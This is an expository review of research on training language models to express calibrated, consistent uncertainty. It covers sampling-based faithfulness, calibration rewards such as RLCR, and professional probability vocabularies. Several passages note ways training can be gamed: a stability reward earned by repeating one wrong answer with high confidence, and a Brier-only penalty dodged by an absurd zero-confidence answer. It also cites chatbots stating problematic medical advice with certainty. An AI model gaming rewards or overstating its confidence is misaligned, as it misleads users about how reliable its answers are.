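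In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) use a model's earlier answers in this way, although they want to keep its answers varied. Before tuning the model, they draw ten samples per question from its full distribution, without settings that favor the most likely words. They express a confidence of 0.6 as "likely" and 0.4 as "somewhat doubtful". A developer who wanted stability could attach the same figures to the leading answer every time.

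Eikema and colleagues start from post-trained models, so post-training may have removed some of the uncertainty before they measure it. The base model is usually better calibrated. Three other papers, *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), *BaseCal* (2026) and *SupportCal* (2026), use it as a reference for correcting the post-trained model's confidence when there is no answer key.

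Base models are often poor at answering questions, but in one version of *BaseCal*, the post-trained model writes the answer and the base model only evaluates it. Another version learns to translate the post-trained model's internal activity into the base model's, which assumes that some of the lost signal remains in the post-trained model's activity.

All this requires access to the earlier model, which developers have but customers and regulators usually don't. The earlier split in answers may also have been a poor guide to accuracy, since a model can repeat a common misconception in every sample even before anyone trains it for consistency.

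A training set for hedging can also go out of date. Yona and colleagues point out that the right hedge depends on what a model knows now, while a training set records what the model knew when the set was compiled. Suppose a base model splits 60/40 and its post-trained version splits 85/15. We can't tell from the splits alone whether post-training sharpened the model's answers or the model learned about a relevant court ruling.

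### Forced choices and sampled reasoning

A developer who has access only to the finished model could tell it to answer just "yes" or "no", collect a hundred samples, and compare the split between the two answers with the credence the model gives when it is allowed to hedge. This test takes little compute, and an outsider could run it.

If a model forced to answer yes or no split 60/40 across repeated trials, that would be some support for a hedge of 60 percent. A unanimous result would be hard to interpret, because a model with a credence of 0.6 that can't hedge does best to say "yes" every time. Consistency training that rewards matching verdicts would also act directly on these forced choices, so it could erase the split even if the model still hedged well in ordinary replies.

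Even when an answer no longer varies, the reasoning that leads to it may still be uncertain. Gani and colleagues cut off a finished chain of reasoning before a given step and sample ten new continuations. The confidence of the step is the share of continuations consistent with the original. They repeat this for up to 20 steps and average the results. For an adviser that always concludes "yes", this could show that the decisive step, such as classifying a room as an office, often differs between samples.

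Averaging confidence across the steps could also hide an uncertain one. If that step has a confidence of 0.6 and the other 19 follow from it with certainty, the average is 0.98. Each sample begins with the earlier steps already in place, so the later ones rest on an assumption that a fresh attempt might not have made. A developer interested in the verdict would do better to look for the least stable step, or to sample whole chains of reasoning and compare their arguments.

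Gani and colleagues also estimated confidence from token probabilities and from the model's internal activity, and the methods gave different results for the same reasoning. On a set of very hard expert questions, they gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scores of 0.61 and 0.82, compared with 0.70 from sampling. Only 11 percent of the model's answers were right. The token method averages the negative logarithms of the leading tokens' probabilities, divides by eight and caps the result at 1, so its score isn't a probability. A score of 0.6 therefore doesn't justify a hedge of "60 percent" until someone has checked, on questions with known answers, how often answers with that score are right.

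### How often the answer is right

Calibration against the truth avoids these difficulties, because it doesn't depend on how the model answers when asked again. The stable hedge passes and the sharpened model fails. A client deciding whether to claim a deduction also needs to know how likely the answer is to be right, and calibration against the truth measures this.

In 2024, Yona and colleagues objected that matching hedges to accuracy asks too much, because a model would have to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it can't, it has to hedge everything equally, which makes the hedges useless. Their concern is reasonable, but they overstate the consequence. The studies of factual questions that Yona and colleagues reviewed in 2026 mostly found discrimination between 0.70 and 0.85. That is imperfect but well above chance, and it is enough for a model to give useful hedges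 of different strengths.

The choice between faithfulness and factual calibration matters in practice. Liu and colleagues measured both for 16 models and found mostly weak to moderate correlations between them. For the four Tulu models, faithfulness correlated with calibration error at 0.30 to 0.58. Higher error is worse, so these models' hedges tended to match their other samples best where those samples were the poorest guide to the truth. Two methods designed to improve factual calibration reduced faithfulness in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, from a range of 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. A developer who judged those methods by faithfulness alone would reject them, even if they made the models' confidence more accurate.

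The main difficulty with matching hedges to how often a model is right is getting an answer key. Many of the questions people bring to an adviser have no recorded outcome, or only get one years later. Somebody also has to choose which group of questions to measure. A model could be right on 60 percent of tax questions but only 30 percent of those about home offices, and a client asking about a home office should hear the lower figure.

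### How far experts disagree

Some questions, such as whether a remark is rude or a summary is fair, have no later outcome to check an answer against. The answer may depend on the judge, and a hedge can then reflect how judges are divided. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) criticise the common practice of treating the majority's answer as correct in such cases. Suppose 60 of 100 people call a remark rude. If "rude" counts as the right answer, a model scores best by being certain of it, and a model that says 60 percent looks underconfident. The practice hides the disagreement among people, much as majority voting hides the variation in a model's own answers.

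Baan and colleagues instead compare the model with the human judgements on each item. They look at how often people chose each answer, how the answers rank and how spread out the judgements are. A stable hedge can meet this standard whether or not the model's own samples vary.

Surveys of experts are expensive, and the result depends on who counts as an expert. Expert agreement is also a poor standard for a hedge when the question has a factual answer. If 60 percent of tax lawyers think a deduction is valid, the chance that a court will agree could be 90 percent or 20 percent, depending on how good the lawyers are and what they have all overlooked. An adviser can avoid confusing agreement with probability by saying "specialists are divided, about 60 to 40" instead of "I'm 60 percent sure".

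### Why the adviser is in doubt

A single percentage also doesn't show why the model is unsure, and the right answer depends on why. Suppose a model splits 60/40 on "Can I deduct my home office?" It may not know the rule well, in which case "probably, about 60 percent" is a good reply. Or it may know that self-employed people can claim and employees can't, but be guessing which the person asking is. In that case, "about 60 percent" could be well calibrated across everyone who asks and still be a bad answer for each of them. The model should instead say "yes if you're self-employed, no if you're an employee", without hedging either half.

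Yona and colleagues give a similar pair of examples. Someone who asks when a film came out may mean the global premiere, so the reply should state that condition and then the date. Someone who asks when an airline first served a meal has asked a clear question, and "I'm not sure, but I think it was in 1908" tells them that the model's knowledge is weak. (The 2024 paper calls ambiguity "epistemic" and missing knowledge "aleatoric", while the 2026 paper uses the words the other way round, as most of the literature does.)

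Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested how well confidence scores perform under different sources of doubt. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one with too little context to answer. The source of doubt matters because a model that lacks knowledge should look the answer up or decline, a model with several good answers can give any of them, and a model facing an ambiguous question should ask what the person means.

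Goloburda and colleagues scored 16 methods on how well they ranked reliable answers above unreliable ones, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Averaged over five models, every method did worse once missing knowledge was no longer the only source of doubt. Asking the model for its confidence scored 0.61 on questions with one right answer, but 0.26 when several answers were acceptable and 0.42 when the test included ambiguous questions. The researchers found that ambiguity and multiple valid answers cause opposite faults. A model that names a different desert animal each time looks unsure although every answer is right, while one that picks one reading of an ambiguous question without saying so can look sure although it has answered something the client didn't ask.

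*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a way to tell ambiguity from missing knowledge. The researcher clarifies the question, draws ten new answers and checks whether they vary much less than before. If they do, ambiguous wording probably caused the earlier variation. The method needs answers that vary, so a developer would have to run it before consistency training and keep the explanation for the variation as well as the percentage.

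Conflicting values are a harder case, because more knowledge or a clearer question may not resolve them. Yona and colleagues mention a related doubt, which they call normative, about how a model is supposed to behave. Suppose a client asks whether it is right to use a loophole that is probably legal. The model can estimate how likely the loophole is to be legal, and in principle a court can show whether that estimate was well judged. But no event would show that using the loophole had a 60 percent chance of being right. An adviser can still answer every client the same way: "It's probably legal, about 60 percent. Whether you should use it depends on how you weigh saving money against paying what you think you owe."

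## Training a model to give the same calibrated answer each time

To hedge consistently, a model must reach the same conclusion each time and express confidence that fits the evidence. Most published methods train only the confidence. They derive it from the model's own samples, an answer key, or both, and they differ in how they affect the conclusion.

### Hedging every sampled answer

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method from Eikema and colleagues, is designed to change a model's hedging without changing its answers. The developer samples a reply from the model, splits it into assertions, and hedges each one to match the model's intrinsic confidence in it, which requires no answer key. Training on many such replies teaches the model to hedge suitably without extra sampling.

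Eikema and colleagues trained on 5,654 questions from PopQA, a difficult set of factual questions. For OLMo2 13B, an open model, training raised the faithfulness score from 0.52 to 0.78, while asking the original model to hedge raised it only to 0.58. The gains were nearly as large on two question sets not used in training, and accuracy fell by less than four percentage points on all three.

As intended, tuning hardly changed the mix of answers, so clients can still get different answers to the same question. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the tuned model named four people in five samples. It called one name "somewhat doubtful", two "unlikely" and one "almost impossible". Each hedge may be fair for the name it describes, but a person who asks once sees only one of them. On PopQA, the tuned model described more than half of its answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". That much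 doubt was reasonable for a model that got only 22 percent of the questions right, but "I don't know" would express it more naturally.

The problem is milder for yes-or-no questions. A model that splits 60/40 on the tax deduction would tell most clients that it's "likely" they can claim and the rest that it's "somewhat doubtful" they can't. Both statements put the chance of a valid claim at about 60 percent, although the second is harder to understand. With more than two possible answers, one client may hear "probably X" and another "possibly Y", and neither learns about the other answer.

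The tuned model was about as faithful at a temperature of zero (0.78) as with unrestricted sampling (0.76), but even at zero, a small change in wording could make it give a different name.

### One reply for the whole distribution

A reply could instead list every plausible answer with the model's probability for each. Two clients who received the same list and probabilities would have the same information, even if sampling made the wording of their replies differ. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether models can write such a reply.

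The SelfReflect metric compares a summary with 50 of the model's sampled answers. One word is hidden in a further answer, and a second model predicts it twice, once from the summary and once from the 50 answers. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the two predictions should match. The score is the average distance between them, so lower is better. When two summaries listed the same options but only one gave percentages, the one with percentages scored better in 83 percent of cases.

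Kirchhof and colleagues tested 16 models on 3,000 factual questions. The table gives the scores, multiplied by 1,000, for three of the larger ones.

| Model | Ordinary answer | Asked to summarise its possible answers | Asked to reason first, then summarise | Shown 20 of its own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

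When these models couldn't see their samples, their summaries reflected their uncertainty less well than their ordinary answers did, and reasoning made the summaries even worse. Four models trained specifically to reason did no better. On 36 percent of the questions, Qwen2.5 72B's reasoned summary offered several answers although its samples all gave the same one. When the models could read 20 of their samples, 15 of the 16 wrote summaries that reflected their uncertainty better than their ordinary answers did, and the smallest model's summaries did equally well.

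These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may predict their own answers more accurately. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a developer can get an accurate hedge just by asking the model for one.

Reading samples before every reply is slow, and 20 samples aren't enough to make the verdict stable. If a model answers "yes" 60 percent of the time and "no" 40 percent, a fresh batch of 20 will have a majority for "yes" about 81 percent of the time, with ties broken at random. Two clients would hear the same leading answer 70 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for single samples. The reported share of "yes" would also vary, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. A developer can avoid the delay and the variation by drawing the samples once, during training, and teaching the model a fixed figure.

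### Turning the spread of samples into a target

The simplest such target is how much the samples agree. *Semantic Entropy as a Regularizer for LLM Calibration* (2026), a blog post about some small experiments, defines the stability of N samples as

s = 1 − H/log N,

where H is the entropy of the sampled answers. If c is the confidence the model states, the reward is 1 − (s − c)², which is highest when the two are equal.

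When trained on 5,000 trivia questions with only the stability reward, the model had an average confidence 22 percentage points above its accuracy. The gap was 5 points with a Brier reward based on the answer key and 13 points with an equal mix of the two rewards. With the stability reward alone, the model also kept swinging between overconfidence and underconfidence. It could earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time and stating high confidence.

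Sample agreement was more useful as a supplement when labelled questions were scarce. With only 1,600 such questions, a second pass of training on the Brier reward reduced accuracy from 50 to 32 percent, while a mixed reward kept it at 44 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could partly be luck.

The formula also suits trivia better than advice. If eight sampled answers to a yes-or-no question split evenly, their stability is 0.67, because the scale reaches zero only when all eight answers are different. A model trained to match its confidence to this score would never state less than 67 percent confidence in a yes-or-no answer.

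Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, deal with this by checking what a given amount of spread means in practice. Their pipeline has three stages:

1. They sample several answers to each question and measure how widely the meanings vary.
2. On questions with known answers, they fit an S-shaped curve that converts this spread into the probability that the model's answer is wrong, a technique called Platt scaling.
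3. They show the model each question with an answer it gave earlier, and use reinforcement learning to train it to state the probability from the second stage.

The second stage can correct for errors that the model repeats consistently. When GPT-5 mini gave ten identical verdicts on a hypothesis, it was wrong about one time in six. A raw agreement score would assign those verdicts 100 percent confidence, whereas a curve fitted to the results would assign them about 83 percent.

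In the third stage, if u is the probability of error that the model states and t is the target, the reward is

1 − max(0.05, |u − t|).

Each question has the same target probability throughout training, and the model loses reward whenever the probability it states is more than five percentage points from that target. This makes the model's stated probabilities more accurate and more stable.

Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia and general-knowledge questions, then tested it on similar questions and on school mathematics. They compared their reward with a Brier reward that uses the answer key directly.

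| Training | Calibration error, similar questions | Discrimination, similar questions | Calibration error, mathematics | Discrimination, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but asked to reason | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Calibrated spread | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The calibrated target did far better on calibration and about as well on discrimination, probably because it gives the model a probability to aim for on each question, while an answer key only shows whether one answer was right. The result comes from only one small model, and Jenane and colleagues call for tests on more models.

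The training doesn't affect the verdict, because the model has already given its answer. The target depends only on the question, so "yes, you can deduct it" and "no, you can't" would receive the same confidence. The curve was fitted to answers sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which are nearly always the model's most likely ones. A developer who used this method for advice would need to sample the verdict at the same temperature. Otherwise, a client could occasionally be told "no, 60 percent" when the model usually answers "yes".

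Sampling several answers may be less useful for judging confidence in more recent models. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. The models' stated confidence had a discrimination (how well it separated right answers from wrong ones) of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Sonnet, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three further samples. All three samples repeated the error in four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight. The exact figures mean little with so few errors, and three samples give only a crude measure of agreement. Developers should still check that agreement is the better guide before training a model's stated confidence to match it.

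### Rewarding the answer and the credence together

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the method of Damani and colleagues, is the closest of these to a recipe for a stable hedge. Its reward, as before, is a point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence q. For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)².

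The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, which leaves p². On the tax question, "yes, 60 percent" scores 0.36 on average and "no, 40 percent" scores 0.16. Both answers are perfectly calibrated, but "no" scores 0.20 lower. The model therefore does best by giving the more likely answer, with its true credence, every time.

RLCR rewards stability only as a by-product of getting the answer right. Unlike a majority-vote reward, its reward depends on which verdict the model gives. If "yes" has a 60 percent chance of being right, always saying "no, 40 percent" would earn less than half as much as always saying "yes, 60 percent".

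Training pushes a model only weakly toward one verdict when the evidence is close. If the likelier answer has probability p of being correct, choosing it earns 2p − 1 more reward on average than choosing its rival, which is 0.80 at 90 percent but only 0.02 at 51 percent. A trained model may therefore keep changing its verdict on near-ties, where its stated credences would be almost the same anyway.

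Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the developer used only the Brier penalty, the model could avoid it by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score doesn't work, because an honest "yes, 60 percent" would on average gain 0.60 for correctness and lose 0.67 for uncertainty, so the absurd answer would still score higher, with its score of zero. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works only if the penalty has an upper limit.

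They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR and another with an ordinary reward for correct answers. Both were trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They tested both models on six other question sets.

| Measure | Ordinary reward, HotpotQA | RLCR, HotpotQA | Ordinary reward, other sets | RLCR, other sets |
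|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 62% | 54% | 56% |
| Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. The model was much less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions, though still better than the untrained model, whose calibration error there was 0.40. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than from telling the model to reflect on its uncertainty. Without that reflection, the error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, whereas a model trained with the ordinary reward still had an error of 0.34 when the reflection was added.

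In *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, MIT EECS's account of the research, Damani says that standard training gives a model no reason to say "I don't know". RLCR doesn't quite provide one either, because it trains a model to give its best guess and state how likely that guess is to be right. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so it can earn at most zero, while even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model states that chance.

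Damani and colleagues found that the accuracy of a model trained with RLCR kept improving as they took a majority vote over more samples. Voting couldn't have helped if the model always gave the same answer to each question. The model therefore fell short of the theorem's ideal, and a developer can't assume that a calibrated model will repeat its verdict.

### Scores and warning markers

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward as RLCR in another form. A model that states confidence q receives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. On factual questions, training reduced the calibration error from 0.38 to 0.05 and raised accuracy slightly, from 34.5 to 35.8 percent. The share of errors stated with more than 70 percent confidence fell from 89 to 4 percent.

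They also trained a model to print a warning marker whenever its reasoning reached a doubtful step. The model earned 5 points for a right answer without the marker and 3.5 for one with it. A wrong answer scored −2 without the marker and 0 with it. The marker lets other software look up the missing fact before the model commits to an answer, which is better than only describing the doubt.

The marker is too crude a hedge. If the chance of being right is p, an answer scores 3.5p on average with the marker and 7p − 2 without it, so the marker raises the average score only when p is below about 57 percent. On the tax question, the model would do best to leave the marker out whether its chance of being right was 60 percent or 99 percent.

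Across six sets of questions, accuracy rose from 18 to 29 percent, and the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38 to 59 percent. Part of the accuracy gain may come from formatting, because the untrained model finished with a proper answer line only 59 percent of the time, while the trained model almost always did.

### Feedback on the model's view of itself

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google (2026) have the model attach a confidence score to every sentence. The main reward is for scores that match how well the sentence agrees with the model's other samples. Smaller rewards cover correct answers and calibration, both judged against an answer key, and the right format.

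The new part is a check on whether the model knows how well it has done. After each reply, the model predicts what share of its confidence scores are close to the sampled agreement. If F is the real share and G the prediction, the quality of this self-assessment is

Z = 1 − (G − F)².

If a reply's faithfulness is above average, the faithfulness part of its training signal is multiplied by 1 + Z. For example, if four out of five scores in a reply are close, that part doubles when the model predicts 80 percent and is multiplied by 1.75 when it predicts 30 percent. Replies with below-average faithfulness get no bonus, so a model can't gain from correctly predicting that it has done badly.

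Liu and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 PopQA questions. Half were questions where, by the model's own estimate, its hedges were most faithful, and half were questions where they were least faithful. They tested the trained model on ten sets of questions. The Brier scores in the table compare the agreement among samples, rather than the model's stated confidence, with the truth.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Same rewards without self-assessment | With self-assessment |
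|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Brier score | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | Faithfulness | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | Brier score | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Both small models became more faithful than GPT-5, which scored 0.61 with a special prompt. The self-assessment mattered most for Qwen, which didn't improve without it. Adding the self-assessment to Llama's training made its samples a poorer guide to the truth.

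Like any reward for faithfulness to current samples, this one could discourage the model from consistently giving the same hedged answer. Once the model always said "yes", the faithfulness reward would push its confidence towards 100 percent, while the calibration reward would pull it back towards 60. The result would depend on how the developer weighted the two rewards. Using the model's answers from before training as the faithfulness target would remove the conflict.

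In a second stage, another model rewrites each reply to express the scores as hedges suited to the audience. Human judges strongly preferred the results to the repetitive hedges of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. This variety is a drawback in advice, because a client told "probably" and another told "there's a fair chance" may form different impressions of the same 60 percent credence. Giving the number as well would prevent that.

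### When there is no answer key

RLCR and the curve-fitting stage of Jenane and colleagues can only be used when each answer can be marked right or wrong. This is easy for trivia and mathematics, but much harder for questions such as whether to accept a job or how to word an apology. Even advice on a tax claim may never be confirmed, because the claim may never be audited.

A developer can train on questions with known answers and hope the habit carries over to other questions, but the evidence on this is mixed. RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 on familiar questions to 0.21 on others, whereas calibrated spread did better on mathematics than on the kind of questions it was trained on. All the test questions also had answer keys, so neither result shows what would happen with everyday advice. Court cases and forecasts resolved after a model's training data ends would be closer to everyday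 advice, because the model has to weigh evidence without having seen the outcome.

Even without known answers to the questions, a developer can make the model's credence more stable by training it to state its average credence across all wordings of a question, whichever wording it is given. Pinneri and Louizos did something similar with the mean score of their paraphrases. The credence should always refer to the same claim, because "yes, 70 percent" and "no, 70 percent" look identical if the developer compares only the numbers. The developer would still need questions with known answers to establish whether a credence of, say, 60 percent is the right level.

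### The same hedge for everything

A model can also become well calibrated by giving every answer the same confidence. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being right on each question in half of a set, and a 50 percent chance on each of the rest. Under RLCR, always stating 100 percent confidence earns an average reward of 0.40, always stating 70 percent earns 0.49, and stating the right figure for each question earns 0.53. More than two-thirds of the possible gain comes from learning a single number, which is much easier than learning to tell the questions apart.

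The trained models did better than a model that always gives its average accuracy as its confidence, but not always by much. On HotpotQA, such a model with 62 percent accuracy would get a Brier score of 0.24, and RLCR scored 0.21. For the model that Guo and colleagues trained, the equivalent figures are 0.23 and 0.17. On the mathematics questions of Jenane and colleagues, the calibration error was only 0.03, but discrimination was 0.67, so a wrong answer still had higher confidence than a right one in about a third of comparisons.

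Clients notice this weakness less than a contradiction, because each hedge sounds reasonable by itself. It would be obvious only to someone who asked many questions and saw that the confidence hardly ever changed.

### A credence that changes with the question

A model's stated confidence may change even when its answer stays the same. Meyer and colleagues kept each model's original answer and asked for its confidence again in different words. In one version they asked how likely the answer was to be wrong and subtracted the result from 100 percent. The stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4 and 9 percent of answers crossed an 80 percent threshold. If a company sent every answer below 80 percent to a human expert, the wording of the confidence question would therefore determine whether some answers were sent.

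A Brier reward already discourages this kind of variation, since the penalty increases with the variance of the credence. But training with only one wording does not reward consistency across others. Varying the wording of both the question and the request for confidence during training would address this.

### A test for stable, calibrated advice

A developer who claims to have trained a model to hedge consistently should be able to show that its verdict and credence both stay the same each time, that the credence is accurate, and that it differs between strong and weak cases. None of these follows from the others. The test needs two sets of questions, settled ones with clear evidence and open ones where the evidence is mixed but the tester knows the outcome. Damani and colleagues' method for HotpotQA can produce matching sets, since a question is settled when all its relevant paragraphs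 are included and open when some are removed.

The tester puts each question in about five wordings, samples ten replies to each at the settings that clients will use, and reports the following for each set:

- **Verdict agreement.** The tester measures this first within one wording and then between wordings.
- **Spread of credence.** This is the standard deviation of the stated credence across all the replies to a question. Every credence should refer to the same claim, so "no, 40 percent" counts as 60 percent for "yes".
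- **Calibration.** Fifty replies to one question are not fifty independent tests, so what matters is the number of questions. With 200 questions at 60 percent confidence, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points.
- **Discrimination.** The tester calculates this within each set, not across the two.

The report should also include accuracy, because the other measures can mislead without it. Suppose the open questions are all yes-or-no, and the evidence gives the likelier answer an 80 percent probability on half of them and 60 percent on the other half. The table shows how five imaginary models would score.

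| Replies on open questions | Accuracy | Verdict agreement | Spread of credence | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier answer, always stated as certain | 70% | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Likelier answer, always "70 percent" | 70% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Either answer, as often as the evidence supports it, with its true probability | 60% | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Likelier answer, credence 10 points too high or too low at random | 70% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
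| Likelier answer with its true probability | 70% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |

The model in the third row has better discrimination than the stable hedge in the last row because it sometimes gives an answer that is probably wrong and assigns it low confidence. This makes its wrong answers easier to spot, but it also means there are more of them.

Scoring settled and open questions together can hide that a model gives the same hedged confidence on every open question. Suppose a model assigns 95 percent confidence to its answers on 100 settled questions and gets 95 right, then assigns 60 percent on 100 open ones and gets 60 right. Its discrimination is 0.75 on the combined set but only 0.50 on each set separately. Its confidence usefully separates settled questions from open ones, but it doesn't show a client with an open question whether their case is stronger or weaker than most.

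The tester should run every test on the model before and after consistency training. On settled questions, the model's answers should agree more often after training, and its confidence should be close to its accuracy. On open questions, agreement may also rise, but the average credence should change only if accuracy changes with it. If the model used to answer "probably yes" and now answers "yes", but is right no more often, the training has made it overconfident.

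## How professionals state graded opinions, and how people use them

A model could pass that test and still be a poor adviser if its clients ignored or misread its hedges. Tax lawyers, intelligence analysts and doctors already give graded opinions, and clients rely on those opinions for serious decisions. It is less certain that members of the public can use a chatbot's hedges equally well.

### Levels of opinion in US tax law

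Most issues in tax law have no clear-cut answer, according to *Tax Opinion Practice* (Rothman, 2011), a lawyer's guide to writing formal opinions. American tax lawyers therefore use set phrases to state how likely a client's position is to survive a challenge. Rothman guesses that if experienced tax lawyers had to put numbers on the main phrases, their answers would average close to these figures.

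| Level | Rough chance of success | What the lawyer means |
|---|---|---|
| Will | 90–95% or more | There is no material risk of being wrong |
| Should | 70–75% | Confidence is fairly high, but the risk of being wrong is not trivial |
| More likely than not | Above 50% | The position will probably succeed |
| Substantial authority | 35–40% | The supporting authorities carry substantial weight against the opposing ones |
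| Reasonable basis | 20–30% | The position is more than merely arguable |

A deduction with a 60 percent chance of being valid would get a "more likely than not" opinion. Clients act on these levels. Under the accounting rules that Rothman describes, a company can record a doubtful tax benefit only if it is more likely than not to hold up. Merger agreements often allow a party to withdraw unless its lawyers deliver an opinion, usually at the "will" level. Each reader can compare the lawyer's confidence with their own threshold.

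Regulations define some of the levels. The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions* explains that "more likely than not" requires a tax preparer to conclude in good faith that a position has more than a 50 percent chance of succeeding on its merits. The preparer can't count the chance that nobody will audit the return, so the probability refers only to whether the position is correct.

Other levels are less precise. "Will" and "should" rest on custom alone, and the regulation that defines "reasonable basis" doesn't give a percentage. Wood LLP's *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion* puts that level at about one in three, while the same law firm's *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before* puts it at 20 or 25 percent.

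Tax lawyers also disagree about near-ties. Some argue that either a position or its opposite must be more likely than not, so a lawyer can always give an opinion one way or the other. Rothman leans towards the view that some questions are too close to call, because the lawyer may have no basis for deciding which side is more likely to be right. An AI could likewise answer "too close to call" consistently instead of picking a side at 51 percent.

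### The fixed vocabulary of intelligence assessments

US intelligence agencies have gone further in defining their terms. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees those agencies, requires analysts to state probabilities in one of two sets of terms.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
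| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Two analysts who call an event "likely" therefore both put its probability between 55 and 80 percent. The directive strongly discourages mixing the two sets of terms, since a reader might think that "likely" and "probable" mean different things. An analyst who does mix them must include a note saying that the paired terms are equivalent.

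Analysts also must separate likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. They can be highly confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in the same estimate for a coup in a country they know little about. New information would be much more likely to change the coup estimate. To prevent confusion, the directive bans analysts from stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

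A shared scale defines each term, but analysts can still disagree about which term fits a case, or all make the same mistake. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* compared the standard phrases that forensic examiners chose for pairs of faces with a statistical estimate of the evidence. For pairs where the evidence favored a match, typically 75 percent of examiners chose a phrase that overstated it. A developer who gave a model a fixed vocabulary would still need to check the model's calibration.

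### A ranked list of diagnoses

Doctors often deal with more than two possible answers. A doctor who isn't sure what is causing a patient's symptoms draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions usually ranked by likelihood. For chest pain, the doctor might consider a strained muscle most likely and acid reflux next, but test first for a heart attack because missing one would be dangerous.

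Tax opinions work poorly when the law might treat a transaction in several ways and none is more likely than not. Rothman gives the example of three possible treatments with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent. A lawyer may be unable to give a "more likely than not" opinion on any of them. A model could instead give every client the same ranked list of all three.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

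A client can go back to a professional and ask why they gave an opinion. The professional remembers the case or has a file on it, and may have new information. ODNI allows analysts to change their judgements, but requires them to state whether a major judgement differs from earlier published ones and to explain what new information or reasoning led to any change.

A chatbot usually starts a new conversation with no record of what it told other clients, and its developer may have replaced the model since. If a client asks why it said 60 percent last month, it may only be able to give a new explanation, which might not match the original reasoning. The developer could help by recording the answers to common questions and announcing when a new model gives a different probability.

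Professionals are also accountable for their opinions. A US tax preparer who takes an unreasonable position can face a penalty of $1,000 or half the income from the work, whichever is greater. A proper scoring rule penalises a model's overconfidence during training, but it doesn't replace having someone responsible when a client loses money. According to The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds*, researchers judged about half of the health answers from five popular chatbots problematic. The chatbots, which hold no medical licence, often sounded certain and refused to answer only twice.

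Professional clients are also more likely to know the vocabulary. An official who reads intelligence reports every week can learn what "likely" means in them. Wood LLP warns that even some people who pay for tax opinions may not realise the wording refers to a standard. Most chatbot users have even less reason to suspect that "probably" has an exact definition.

### What readers hear in "probably"

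Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave percentages for 19 phrases. Thimons's *Tidy Tuesday* (2026) calculates how much their answers varied.

| Phrase | Median | Range without the lowest and highest tenths |
|---|---|---|
| About even | 50% | 50–50% |
| Better than even | 60% | 51–65% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
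| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Probable | 75% | 60–85% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |

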